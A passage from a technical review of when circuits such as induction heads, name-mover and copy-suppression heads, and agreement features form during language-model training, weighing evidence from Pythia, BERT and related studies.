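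The training schedule could still have influenced when the deeper models changed, although Olsson and colleagues ruled out scheduled changes as an explanation for the change itself. In the small models, the learning-rate warm-up lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the 1 to 3 billion range, and the weight decay dropped at about 5 billion, the end of the other range. Neither is likely to be the cause, because one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump.

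### What the experiments show about cause

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues note that the model may be learning at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that help with long contexts. They ran two kinds of experiment to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning.

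One used the modified architecture that lets one-layer models improve, which they call "smeared key". Each head *h* uses a blend of the keys at a position *j* and at the position before it:

new key at *j* = σ(α) × key at *j* + (1 − σ(α)) × key at *j* − 1

Here α is a number that the head learns in training, and σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. This lets a head look for "the token after an earlier A" without help from a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now go through the sudden change and two-layer models might do so earlier, and both happened. The modified two-layer model and its control trained in exactly the same way, so the amount of text a model needs before the change depends on how hard the circuit is to build and isn't a fixed property of the data.

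The other experiment removes heads from trained models, which researchers call ablation. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, for one head at a time, at checkpoints throughout training:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to use their saved attention patterns.
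3. Compare the in-context learning scores of the two runs.

In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. This is probably because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

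Step 2 keeps the induction head's attention pattern fixed, but a previous-token head contributes by shaping that pattern. Removing a previous-token head in this way therefore leaves the induction head working, and the induction head's measured effect includes the previous-token head's contribution.

Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations in small models with MLPs only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement, because removing a head can also disrupt the MLPs that read its output. Oddly, removing one induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs had the opposite effect to removing the others. Another odd case was a head in the six-layer attention-only model that developed late in training and wasn't an induction head. Removing it looked much like undoing the phase change.

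They didn't ablate heads in the full-scale models at all, because the cost grows faster than the size of the model. By their estimate it rises with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger costs about ten thousand times as much. They rate their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
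| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the remaining evidence comes from examples and analogy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copies repeated random sequences and also attends to the matching words when the model translates between English, French and German. Induction heads may therefore plausibly do more than literal copying, but we can't tell from a few selected heads what share of in-context learning they account for. I also put less weight on the coincidence in timing at this size, because with 15 checkpoints, two unrelated changes could easily fall between the same two checkpoints.

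### One jump, two stages

A change that looks like one jump when checkpoints are far apart can have several parts. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only model with 3.4 million parameters and saved it every 10 updates, producing 5,000 checkpoints. Each update used 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They kept the learning rate constant, so learning-rate warm-up could not have caused any of the changes during training.

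They divided the run into stages with a measure called the local learning coefficient. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is one setting of all the weights. At some points, many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, and mathematicians call such points degenerate. The coefficient, written λ, is low where the landscape is very degenerate. In simple cases it is a sum over the weights:

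- A weight adds 1/2 if the loss rises with the square of a small change to it.
- A weight adds 1/4 if the loss rises with the fourth power, which is much flatter near the bottom.
- A weight adds nothing if changing it has no effect.

With three weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂² + w₃², λ is 1.5. If the third weight has no effect, λ is 1. It is also 1 for w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, where every weight matters but two matter less. λ can thus serve as a count of the weights the model effectively uses, or as a measure of its complexity.

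The general definition uses volume. Take all the settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m is another property of the landscape, equal to 1 in the simplest cases. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, because there are many ways to be nearly as good as the best setting.

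No one can compute this exactly for a language model, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it. Starting from a checkpoint's weights w*, they take small noisy steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards w* to keep the steps nearby. They then calculate:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training samples and β controls how strongly the steps favour low loss. The estimate is low if the weights can move around without raising the loss much. The theory strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained model hasn't reached. The estimates were stable anyway, and Hoogland and colleagues regard explaining this as an open theoretical problem.

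They smoothed the curve of λ over training and put a boundary wherever it levelled off. The token counts below are their update numbers multiplied by 102,400.

| Stage | Updates | Token count (billions) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | 0 to 0.09 | Predicts each token from the one before it (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | 0.09 to 0.67 | Starts to use position, and learns common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams) |
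| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.67 to 0.87 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 0.87 to 1.74 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 1.74 to 5.12 | No significant change found |

The induction circuit forms during LM3 and LM4. Two heads in the first layer start attending to the previous token during LM3 and continue to strengthen in LM4, when two heads in the second layer acquire the induction pattern. The weights of these heads begin to line up earlier, during LM2, so that the second-layer heads read from the part of the residual stream that the first-layer heads write to. At that point, neither the attention patterns nor the model's predictions show much sign of induction.

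With checkpoints at the Pythia token counts of 0.54, 1.07 and 2.10 billion, all of LM3 would fall in the first gap and the end of LM4 in the second, so a plot would show one rise. Checkpoints every 10 updates show the circuit assembling over about 1.1 billion tokens, a fifth of this run, with the previous-token heads leading. The same 1.1 billion tokens would be under 0.4% of Pythia's 300 billion, so the change can accurately be called sudden or gradual, depending on the time scale.

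The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time axis and the tolerance for calling the curve level, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. But when they repeated the run with four other random seeds, LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs, though LM5 split into further stages in three of them. The head scores, which are measured independently of λ, also show previous-token heads forming before induction heads. The written definition of the prefix-matching score has the head attending to the earlier A, whereas an induction head attends to the B after it. This is probably a slip in the description, and the in-context learning score improves in the same stage regardless.

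λ also behaves unexpectedly in LM3, where it falls as if the model became simpler while building previous-token heads. Under singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that λ comes from, one would expect training to move towards settings with lower loss and higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that interactions between heads are responsible but leave the explanation open. Their results link changes in λ to changes in the circuit but don't establish that either causes the other.

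A one-layer control model reached its best bigram predictions, started using position and began to learn n-grams at update 900, the same checkpoint as the two-layer model. Depth therefore did not affect the timing of these simpler skills. The control model also had a dip in λ followed by a bump in the loss, although one-layer models of this kind can't form the usual induction circuit. This means a bump in the loss is not enough to date induction heads without the head scores. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a comparable progression on synthetic data and gives evidence that the simpler solutions delay the final one.

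Comparing the two studies weakly suggests that the number of tokens processed predicts the timing of the change better than the number of updates. The small models of Olsson and colleagues changed after about 1 to 3 billion tokens, or roughly 950 to 2,900 updates. In the model of Hoogland and colleagues, induction heads formed between 0.87 and 1.74 billion tokens, or 8,500 to 17,000 updates. The token counts are within a factor of two of each other, while the update counts differ by a factor of six to nine. The evidence is weak because the two sets of models also differ in data, context size, learning rate and vocabulary (65,536 tokens against 5,000). Runs that change only the batch size are a much better test.

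### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads are another candidate explanation for in-context learning, besides induction heads. They are attention heads whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, and later parts of the model can then apply that task to a new word. In the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, up:", the task is giving the opposite. A model can't answer "down" by copying, because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

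*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two types of head in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 family models. It treats them as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

The distinction between induction heads and function-vector heads narrows the claim that induction heads account for in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues deliberately measured in-context learning as the fall in loss over a long context, not as performance on tasks with a few worked examples. Long documents often repeat names and phrases, so induction heads could account for most of the 0.4 nats and still contribute little to a task such as giving opposites. The correlation between the two types of head also complicates ablations. If some heads do some of both, removing the strongest induction heads may also weaken the function-vector mechanism,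 and an experimenter who scores heads only for induction would attribute the whole drop in performance to induction.

The in-context learning score is flat after the phase change, so it can't be used to tell whether another mechanism forms later or gradually takes over. Olsson and colleagues say their evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. To find when function-vector heads form, researchers have to score those heads directly at each checkpoint, because neither the loss bump nor the prefix-matching score can stand in for that measurement. Induction heads form and models start using long contexts between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training, but models may learn to pick up new tasks from examples at a different time.

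## Indirect objects and greater-than in the Pythia models

A model can have induction heads and still fail at indirect objects and greater-than, because both tasks need other components too. Tigges and colleagues tracked performance on these tasks, and the heads behind it, as the Pythia models trained. They concluded that the abilities and the heads appear at similar token counts whatever the model's size. This is the main evidence that size barely affects when circuits form. It supports only a rough version of that claim, since "similar" covers a range of about a factor of four, and the largest models learned indirect objects more slowly than the mid-sized ones.

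### Four tasks and seven model sizes

Besides indirect objects, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, the study includes a gendered-pronoun task. The model continues a sentence such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", and its score is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". The corrupted version replaces "Paul" with "Mary". The test set also contains sentences that favour "she", so a model can't do well by always preferring "he".

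The pronoun and indirect-object sets have only 70 sentences each, but Tigges and colleagues report that larger indirect-object sets didn't give significantly better results. They measured performance in seven of the eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (their plots leave out the 1.0B model).

The study has narrower evidence about attention heads than about performance. It has head curves only for indirect objects and greater-than, because MLPs perform most of the computation in the pronoun and agreement tasks. Its circuit analysis covers models only up to 2.8 billion parameters, so it has only performance curves for the two largest models.

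### Size and the speed of learning

On each task, every model except the smallest finished training with about the same score. Once a model had started to learn a task, its score rarely fell by much. For example, the 2.8B model's score on the pronoun task dipped only slightly after the model had learned it.

Larger models learned faster, but only up to a point. All models above 70M learned the gendered-pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and so did all models above 160M on greater-than. The pattern was less regular for indirect objects. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, the 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of the 160M model, and the 70M model never learned the task. Tigges and colleagues describe this as a ceiling on learning speed, which surprised them because earlier work had found that larger models learn some tasks faster.

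A limit on how fast models can learn a task doesn't mean that models of all sizes learn it at the same time. Timing was nearly equal across sizes for greater-than, at least above 160M. On indirect objects, the 160M and 12B models learned at a similar pace despite being about 75 times apart in size, but models between them learned faster. Comparing only those two models would therefore miss the benefit of size that appears between 160M and 2.8B.

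It isn't clear why the largest models were slower. Pythia's peak learning rate falls with model size, which could have delayed learning, but the rates don't closely match the timing. The 410M and 2.8B models were both in the fastest group, although the 410M model's peak rate was nearly twice as high. The 6.9B model was slower than the 2.8B model, although its peak rate was only a quarter lower. Depth doesn't explain the difference between those two models, since both have 32 layers with 32 heads each. With one run per size, chance could also account for some of the difference.

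Tigges and colleagues checked whether the ceiling also applies to harder tasks, using accuracy figures that the Pythia developers had collected during training. They looked at four multiple-choice benchmarks:

- SciQ has 13,679 science exam questions.
- ARC Easy has 5,197 of the easier questions from a set of school science exams.
- PIQA has about 21,000 questions about physical common sense.
- WinoGrande has about 44,000 short language problems that most people find easy.

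On all four benchmarks, each increase in size sped up learning by less than the one before. This makes it less likely that the ceiling is a quirk of four very simple tasks. However, larger models could still learn sooner even with diminishing gains, and the benchmark results don't cover circuits. The WinoGrande plot only covers accuracies from 50%, which is chance, to about 65%, so it shows little learning to compare across sizes.

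### When the heads appear

In most of the models, induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens, and greater-than performance rises immediately afterwards. Successor heads appear over a similar stretch of training. Tigges and colleagues report that name-mover heads appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in indirect-object performance. Copy-suppression heads appear on the same time scale.

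Name-mover heads come closest to a sudden change, because they already score very highly when they emerge. Copy-suppression heads form at different speeds and reach different strengths across models. Successor-head scores rise and eventually decline, but greater-than performance doesn't. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may be performing the task by then, each with a larger effect on the logits.

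Some of this contrast probably comes from how the heads are scored. The name-mover and successor scores count the names or items that a head gets right, so both can jump when a steadily improving head starts getting many of them right at about the same time. The copy-suppression score has no right-or-wrong threshold, so it shows slow growth better.

The released checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart at this stage, so they can't show whether the rises are sudden. "Immediately afterwards" can't mean much less than one checkpoint later, so these curves are only weak evidence for the order in which induction heads and greater-than performance emerge.

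The plots also differ between the two published versions of the study. In the workshop version, Tigges and colleagues plotted one head of each type per model, choosing the head in the circuit that developed the behaviour earliest. In the later version, they plotted normalised sums. Both versions give the same token ranges.

Comparing models by their earliest name-mover head should favour large models, because a model with more heads has more chances to produce an early one. The 160M model has 144 heads and the 2.8B model has 1,024. If the 2.8B model still doesn't get its first name-mover head clearly sooner, that is slightly stronger evidence for similar timing than a comparison of typical heads would be.

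I wouldn't compare the strengths of copy-suppression heads across models, because the plots in the workshop version may use different units. The scale for these heads runs to about 0.4 on the plot that compares models, but only to 0.006 on the plot for the 160M model alone. Tigges and colleagues count a head as copy-suppressing only if its score is above 10%, yet they list two such heads in the finished 160M circuit, one that helps the right answer and one that works against it.

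Larger models also tend to use more heads for the same task. Tigges and colleagues correlated model size with the average number of components in the circuit, and found 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect objects and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. They had at most six models. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for greater-than does.

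### Whether the heads cause the improvement

Tigges and colleagues argue that these heads contribute most to performance and appear as performance rises or just before, so we can be "reasonably sure" that they cause the rise. They also suggest that a limit on how fast the heads can form may explain why larger models don't learn faster.

They support the claim that the heads contribute most with a causal method, path patching, which they applied to the indirect-object circuit. To test whether head A matters because of what it sends to head B:

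1. Run the model on a normal sentence and on an altered one in which the other name is correct, and save what every head outputs.
2. Run the normal sentence again with A's output taken from the altered run and all other heads held at their normal outputs. Record what B now computes.
3. Run the normal sentence a third time with only B changed, to the values from step 2, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

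They then divided the effect of the identified heads at each stage of the circuit by the effect of all heads at that stage. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. The identified heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at the earlier stages, where induction or duplicate-token heads feed into S-inhibition heads, which in turn steer the name-movers. These figures held for models from 160M to 2.8B parameters.

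This is good evidence about how the models do the task once they can do it. It is weak evidence about why performance began to rise, because Tigges and colleagues ran the test only on checkpoints where every type of head was already in the circuit. In the workshop version, the first labelled point on the token axis of these plots is 30 billion tokens, several times later than the window of 2 to 8 billion. Many other things change in a model during that window, and one of them could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

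The proposed explanation for the ceiling has a more specific gap. The two models that learned indirect objects unexpectedly slowly, 6.9B and 12B, are also the two for which we have no circuits, so we don't know whether their name-mover heads formed late or formed on time and took longer to have an effect.

### Performance falls before it rises

On the indirect-object task, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that Pythia models go through a period in training when they usually give the wrong name ("John" in the standard example) a higher logit than the right one. They measured accuracy as the share of sentences in which the right name gets the higher logit, so a model that favors neither name scores 50%. Accuracy starts near 50%, falls well below it, and later rises to near 100%.

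| Model | Update with the lowest accuracy | Token count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 32% |
| 410M | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 29% |
| 1.0B | 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 36% |
| 6.9B | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 32% |
| 12B | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 42% |

The low point comes at update 1,000 or 2,000 in all five models, including the two sizes for which Tigges and colleagues had no circuits. This independently supports similar timing across model sizes. The 1.0B model reaches its low point one checkpoint before the others, which would fit with mid-sized models learning fastest, but a difference of one checkpoint in one run is very weak evidence.

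The dip is a change in relative preference, not a confident mistake. At the lowest point, the 160M model gives the wrong name a probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and in almost 99% of sentences its top prediction is neither name. Its general language ability doesn't get worse either, as its loss on a fixed sample of text falls from 3.73 to 3.14 to 2.96 at updates 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

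Dahiya and Blondin explain the dip as a gap between two developments. Heads that copy names into the prediction appear early, and they copy the repeated name. Heads that suppress the repeated name appear later. They tested the copying half of this at the low point of each model:

1. They replaced the output of each head in turn and kept the heads whose removal helped the right answer. That left 21 of 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1.0B model.
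2. On new sentences with new names, they replaced the output of all those heads at once with their average output on sentences where no name repeats. The logit difference improved by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 respectively.
3. They changed only the information the heads read at the first "John", so that it came from a different name. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3.

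Step 3 is the most informative because it shows that the heads pass on whichever name they read. A head that only favoured "John" wouldn't switch to another name. In the 160M model, the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.09 on that test, while none of 200 sets of similar heads improved it by more than 0.06. In a second 160M model, used for finer measurements, the corresponding figures were 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best comparison set, so the choice of heads is less clear-cut there.

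Several of the harmful heads are also on Tigges and colleagues' lists of helpful heads. They describe head 6 in layer 4 of the 160M model as a name-mover from about 4 billion tokens, but Dahiya and Blondin find that at 4.19 billion tokens it is among the five heads that push hardest towards the wrong name. Two of the four name-movers in the finished 160M circuit are also in the harmful set. As a group, the harmful heads in that model later become helpful.

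The name-mover score becomes high when the model learns to copy a name, and at first this ability makes the model worse at the indirect-object task. Tigges and colleagues are right that name-mover heads appear during or just before the rise in performance, but the heads can't be enough to cause it.

### The late arrival of suppression

To study suppression, Dahiya and Blondin found the head in each finished model whose removal most reduced the model's preference for the right name, then traced that head back through training. In the 160M model this is head 9 in layer 8, the helpful one of the two heads that Tigges and colleagues had identified as copy-suppressing. The last column of the table gives the head's direct effect on the logit of the repeated name, and a negative value means the head lowers it.

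| Update | Token count | Attention from the last token to the second "John" | Direct push on "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 0.934 | −6.220 |

This head's attention rises from under 1% to 85% between neighbouring checkpoints, at 4.19 and 6.29 billion tokens. Its effect on the answer builds up much more slowly, and at 6.29 billion tokens it has reached only about a fifth of its final value. Measuring attention alone would therefore make the head's formation look abrupt and complete by 6.29 billion tokens.

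The corresponding head in the 410M model switches on in the same interval, with attention rising from 0.06 to 0.72. Its attention then falls to 0.34 by the end of training, though its effect on the wrong name keeps growing, from −0.25 at 6.29 billion tokens to −2.1 at the end. For the 1.0B model, Dahiya and Blondin measured only the low point and the end of training, so its head could have formed at any time between.

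They also tested causation directly by copying the finished head's weights into the same head at the low point, leaving the rest of the early model unchanged. In the 160M model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85 and accuracy from 32% to 69%. Accuracy rose to 89% in the 410M model and 81% in the 1.0B model. The copied weights closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the early and finished logit differences in the 160M, 410M and 1.0B models, respectively.

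The transplant shows that the early models lacked something this head later learned, and that their other parts could already use it. It's the best evidence so far that the growth of suppression causes much of the improvement on indirect objects. It isn't conclusive about the original training run, because the transplanted weights had been trained on 300 billion tokens, and the head was much weaker at 6.29 billion tokens, when performance was recovering. Other heads also matter, since the finished 160M model still gets 78% of sentences right without this one.

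Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying comes before suppression. They suggest that suppression may be useful only once the model tends to predict the repeated name, or that the order may come from the training data. If suppression does depend on copying, any effect of model size on when copying forms would also affect when the whole circuit forms.

### Greater-than has a related reversal

Dahiya and Blondin also tested greater-than. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they replaced the model's internal state at the token "32" with the state from a sentence with a different starting year. At the end of training, this lowered the task score by about 0.7 in the 160M, 410M and 1.0B models, as expected if the models use the starting year. At update 1,000, or 2.10 billion tokens, it raised the score by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.32. So the models already had information about the year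 at that stage, but it was lowering their scores.

Induction may explain why the score first falls and then rises. An induction head at the second "17" attends to the token that followed the first "17", which is "32", and raises its probability. This would lower the score, because 32 isn't greater than 32 and the scoring rule counts it as a wrong answer. The same attention also brings the starting year to the end of the sentence, where later components could use it to favour higher numbers once they developed. Neither group of researchers tested this directly, but it would fit with greater-than performance rising just after induction heads appear.

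The evidence for a dip below chance is weaker on the greater-than task than on indirect objects. At 2.10 billion tokens, the 410M model already got 55% of greater-than sentences right, so at least one model used the year harmfully without falling below chance. Xu found a strong induction head in the 1.0B model at the same checkpoint, when the year information was still harmful, so induction heads probably came first in that model.

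### How much "similar" can hide

Name-mover heads appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, a fourfold range that contains three checkpoints. The models with indirect-object circuits range from 160M to 2.8B parameters, a factor of about 17. Tigges and colleagues give ranges for all the models together and no fitted date for each model, so the 2.8B model could have formed these heads after a quarter as many tokens as the 160M model. Their results do rule out a much larger effect, such as a date that moved in proportion to the number of parameters.

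Tigges and colleagues had only one run per size, so random variation between runs is another problem, though later work suggests it's manageable. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine more 160M runs from PolyPythia, a collection of repeated Pythia runs. Three changed the random seed, three the order of the data and three only the initial weights. Accuracy on indirect objects fell below chance in all nine, to between 15% and 36%. The dip is therefore repeatable, and since it also appeared in the runs with reordered data, one unusual stretch of text probably didn't cause it. These figures give the depth of the dip but not when it happened in training.

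*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that a simpler type of head, which attends to the previous token, emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every random seed of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. This is encouraging for the one-run comparisons, but name-mover heads depend on more of the model, so their timing could vary more.

The released checkpoints are too far apart to show precisely when accuracy is lowest. The released 160M model has its lowest measured accuracy at update 2,000, but the neighbouring checkpoints are at 1,000 and 3,000, so the true low point could be almost anywhere between them. The second 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin used has a checkpoint every 50 updates around the dip, and its accuracy is lowest at update 2,850. The two runs could have reached their low points at the same update or at updates nearly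 a factor of three apart.

All Pythia sizes share a batch size, data order and warm-up schedule, and warm-up probably ends during the period when name-mover heads appear. More seeds wouldn't remove this problem.

The choice of tasks also makes the finding more likely. Tigges and colleagues wanted tasks that even small models could do, and all but the smallest model finish with about the same score on them, which leaves little for extra parameters to improve. They say that harder tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow more kinds of solution, might well show different trends. They also note that all the models come from one family with a shared architecture and training setup, and that they didn't examine how models compensate when individual heads change. In the workshop version, they add that developers usually fine-tune open models after pretraining, which could change the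 circuits in other ways.

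## Subject-verb agreement and other grammatical mechanisms

Agreement is harder to date than the other three mechanisms because it has no recognisable type of head to follow through training. Tigges and colleagues therefore tracked only performance and the list of components in the circuit. Other researchers have looked for grammar in the model's internal features and in attention patterns that follow sentence structure. Together, these methods suggest that agreement develops between about 0.5 and 4 billion tokens in Pythia, but there is less evidence on the effect of model size than there is for induction heads.

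### Agreement in the Pythia models

For subject-verb agreement, as for their other three tasks, Tigges and colleagues report similar timing across model sizes and a limit to how much extra parameters speed up learning. They say where that limit lies for the other tasks but not for agreement, and they give no token count for agreement.

The 70M model learned the task, but its score fell markedly towards the end of training, the only clear decline reported. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones, so it can fall because the model moves probability to other words, even if it doesn't choose the wrong form more often. For example, if the probabilities of the right and wrong forms fall from 30% and 10% to 15% and 5%, the score halves from 0.20 to 0.10, though the right forms are still three times as likely. The decline also affects estimates of when the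 ability emerged. A rule such as "half the final value" would date emergence too early in the 70M model, because its final score is low.

Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each circuit changed between checkpoints. They divided the number of components shared by two versions of a circuit by the number that appeared in either, and gave more weight to recent checkpoints. Circuits in larger models tended to change less, and those in the 70M and 160M models changed most. The circuits gradually came to resemble their final versions, with components entering and leaving during training. This measures how stable a circuit is and doesn't show when it formed.

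MLPs contribute most to subject-verb agreement, but they can't move information between positions, so the model also needs attention. In "The keys on the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", so at least one attention head must carry the information that "keys" is plural to that position. When the subject comes directly before the verb, much less information has to move. Easy and hard cases of agreement could therefore depend on different components and appear at different times.

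### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed the features behind agreement through training. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal vectors that becomes active for a particular kind of input, such as plural nouns. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries, with no direct way to match their entries. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together:

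1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the vector x at the same layer and position in each.
2. Combine these vectors into one set of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b). The sum runs over the checkpoints c, E_c is a table of learned weights for checkpoint c, b is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's vector from the shared strengths with its own weights, as D_c f + b_c.
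4. Train the crosscoder to reduce the rebuilding error, with a penalty on active features so that only a few are active at once.

A feature can matter at one checkpoint and be nearly absent from another, because D_c differs between them. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B, using about 400 million tokens of text for each model.

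They chose the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and changes in the middle-layer vectors. For Pythia and OLMo, the test sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. Pythia's accuracy was near 50%, or chance, at 0.13 billion tokens and above 90% at 4.19 billion. A smaller step at 1.07 billion suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals ("The octopi have") before cases where a distracting clause separates the subject from the verb. (Their labels for these checkpoints, from 128M to 286B, fit a rounded 2 million tokens per update. The counts here use Pythia's exact batch, which puts the final checkpoint at 299.9 billion.)

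OLMo's accuracy rose at 2 billion tokens and again at 4 billion, then mostly levelled off after 33 billion. BLOOM's rose at 6 billion and levelled off after 55 billion. These figures are weak evidence about differences between the families, partly because OLMo's public checkpoints start too late to show a rise before 2 billion tokens.

### How the features' effects were measured

To find the features that matter for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues estimated what would happen if they switched each one off:

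m = log probability of the wrong verb form − log probability of the right one

indirect effect = m with the feature set to zero − m normally

A positive indirect effect means that the feature was helping. They estimated it with integrated gradients, as Tigges and colleagues did for edges, and then compared checkpoints:

relative indirect effect at a checkpoint = size of the effect there ÷ total size of the effects at all the checkpoints compared

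To check this measure, they switched off the ten most important features one at a time. For the three kinds of agreement with irregular plurals or distractors, the measure's ranking of Pythia features closely matched the resulting changes, with rank correlations from 0.92 to 0.98. A simpler measure, based on the size of each feature's weights in D_c, gave correlations from 0.32 to 0.94.

The table shows some of the features in Pythia 1B, with the relative indirect effect at each checkpoint.

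| The feature responds to | 1.07 billion tokens | 4.19 billion | 299.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The word or fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that Pythia begins with detectors for specific tokens and later develops more general grammatical ones. Most of these rows fit this pattern, but the "man" feature matters early, almost disappears and then returns. The preposition feature may matter because the noun after a preposition probably isn't the subject (as in "on the cabinet"), but they didn't test this. They acknowledge that the feature labels are partly subjective, because people assign them by reading the text that activates each feature most.

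The relative measure also omits the size and sign of an effect. A value of 0.99 could be a large share of a tiny effect, and a feature that hurts agreement at one checkpoint and helps equally at another gets the same value at both. Reversals like this happen in Pythia, where some of the heads that later help the model identify indirect objects begin by pushing it towards the wrong name.

Features kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Among the 100 most important features in Pythia, many mattered at both 4.19 billion tokens and the end of training, but others mattered mainly at one of the two. At 6 billion tokens, BLOOM had a main-verb detector that worked only in English. Later, more of its important features served several languages. Languages shared clearly more of these features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially languages in the Latin script, though accuracy was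 similar at the two checkpoints. Arabic and Hindi shared less, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets.

The crosscoders can't show whether a feature forms suddenly. The preposition feature could have formed at any point between 4.19 billion and 299.9 billion tokens, a seventyfold range. The rise in accuracy from chance to over 90% covers a thirtyfold range of token counts but only about 1.4% of the run, so whether it looks sudden depends on whether the token axis is linear or logarithmic.

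The Pythia crosscoder is also least accurate for the final checkpoint. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the model's middle-layer vectors with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1.07 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4.19 billion and 0.54 at the end. The crosscoder may therefore miss some late features. It covers only one layer and doesn't show whether heads or MLPs produced a feature. All three models in the study have about 1 billion parameters, so it gives no evidence about the effect of size.

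### Syntactic attention in BERT

Earlier evidence that grammar can arrive suddenly comes from BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues studied syntactic attention structure, the tendency of certain heads to attend to a word's grammatical relatives, such as a verb's object. They measured it in three steps:

1. For each head, treat the word with the strongest attention link to the current word as a guess at its grammatical parent, the word it depends on.
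2. For each type of grammatical relation, choose the head that guesses best.
3. Calculate the share of words for which the chosen heads guess correctly.

Related words are often neighbours, so a head that simply attends to adjacent words gets some credit.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three random seeds. In each run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates. Syntactic attention spiked at the start of the drop and then levelled off, and accuracy on BLiMP began to climb soon afterwards. They dated each change to the point where the curve's slope increased most, which marks the beginning of a rise. The learning-rate warm-up had ended by update 10,000, well before this transition, whereas in Pythia the warm-up may coincide with some of the changes.

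With 256 sequences of 512 tokens per update, the drop happened between 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper gives about 13 million tokens for 100,000 updates, but its batch size implies 13 billion.) This timing is close to Pythia's for subject-verb agreement, but the match means little because BERT is trained to predict only the hidden 15% of its tokens.

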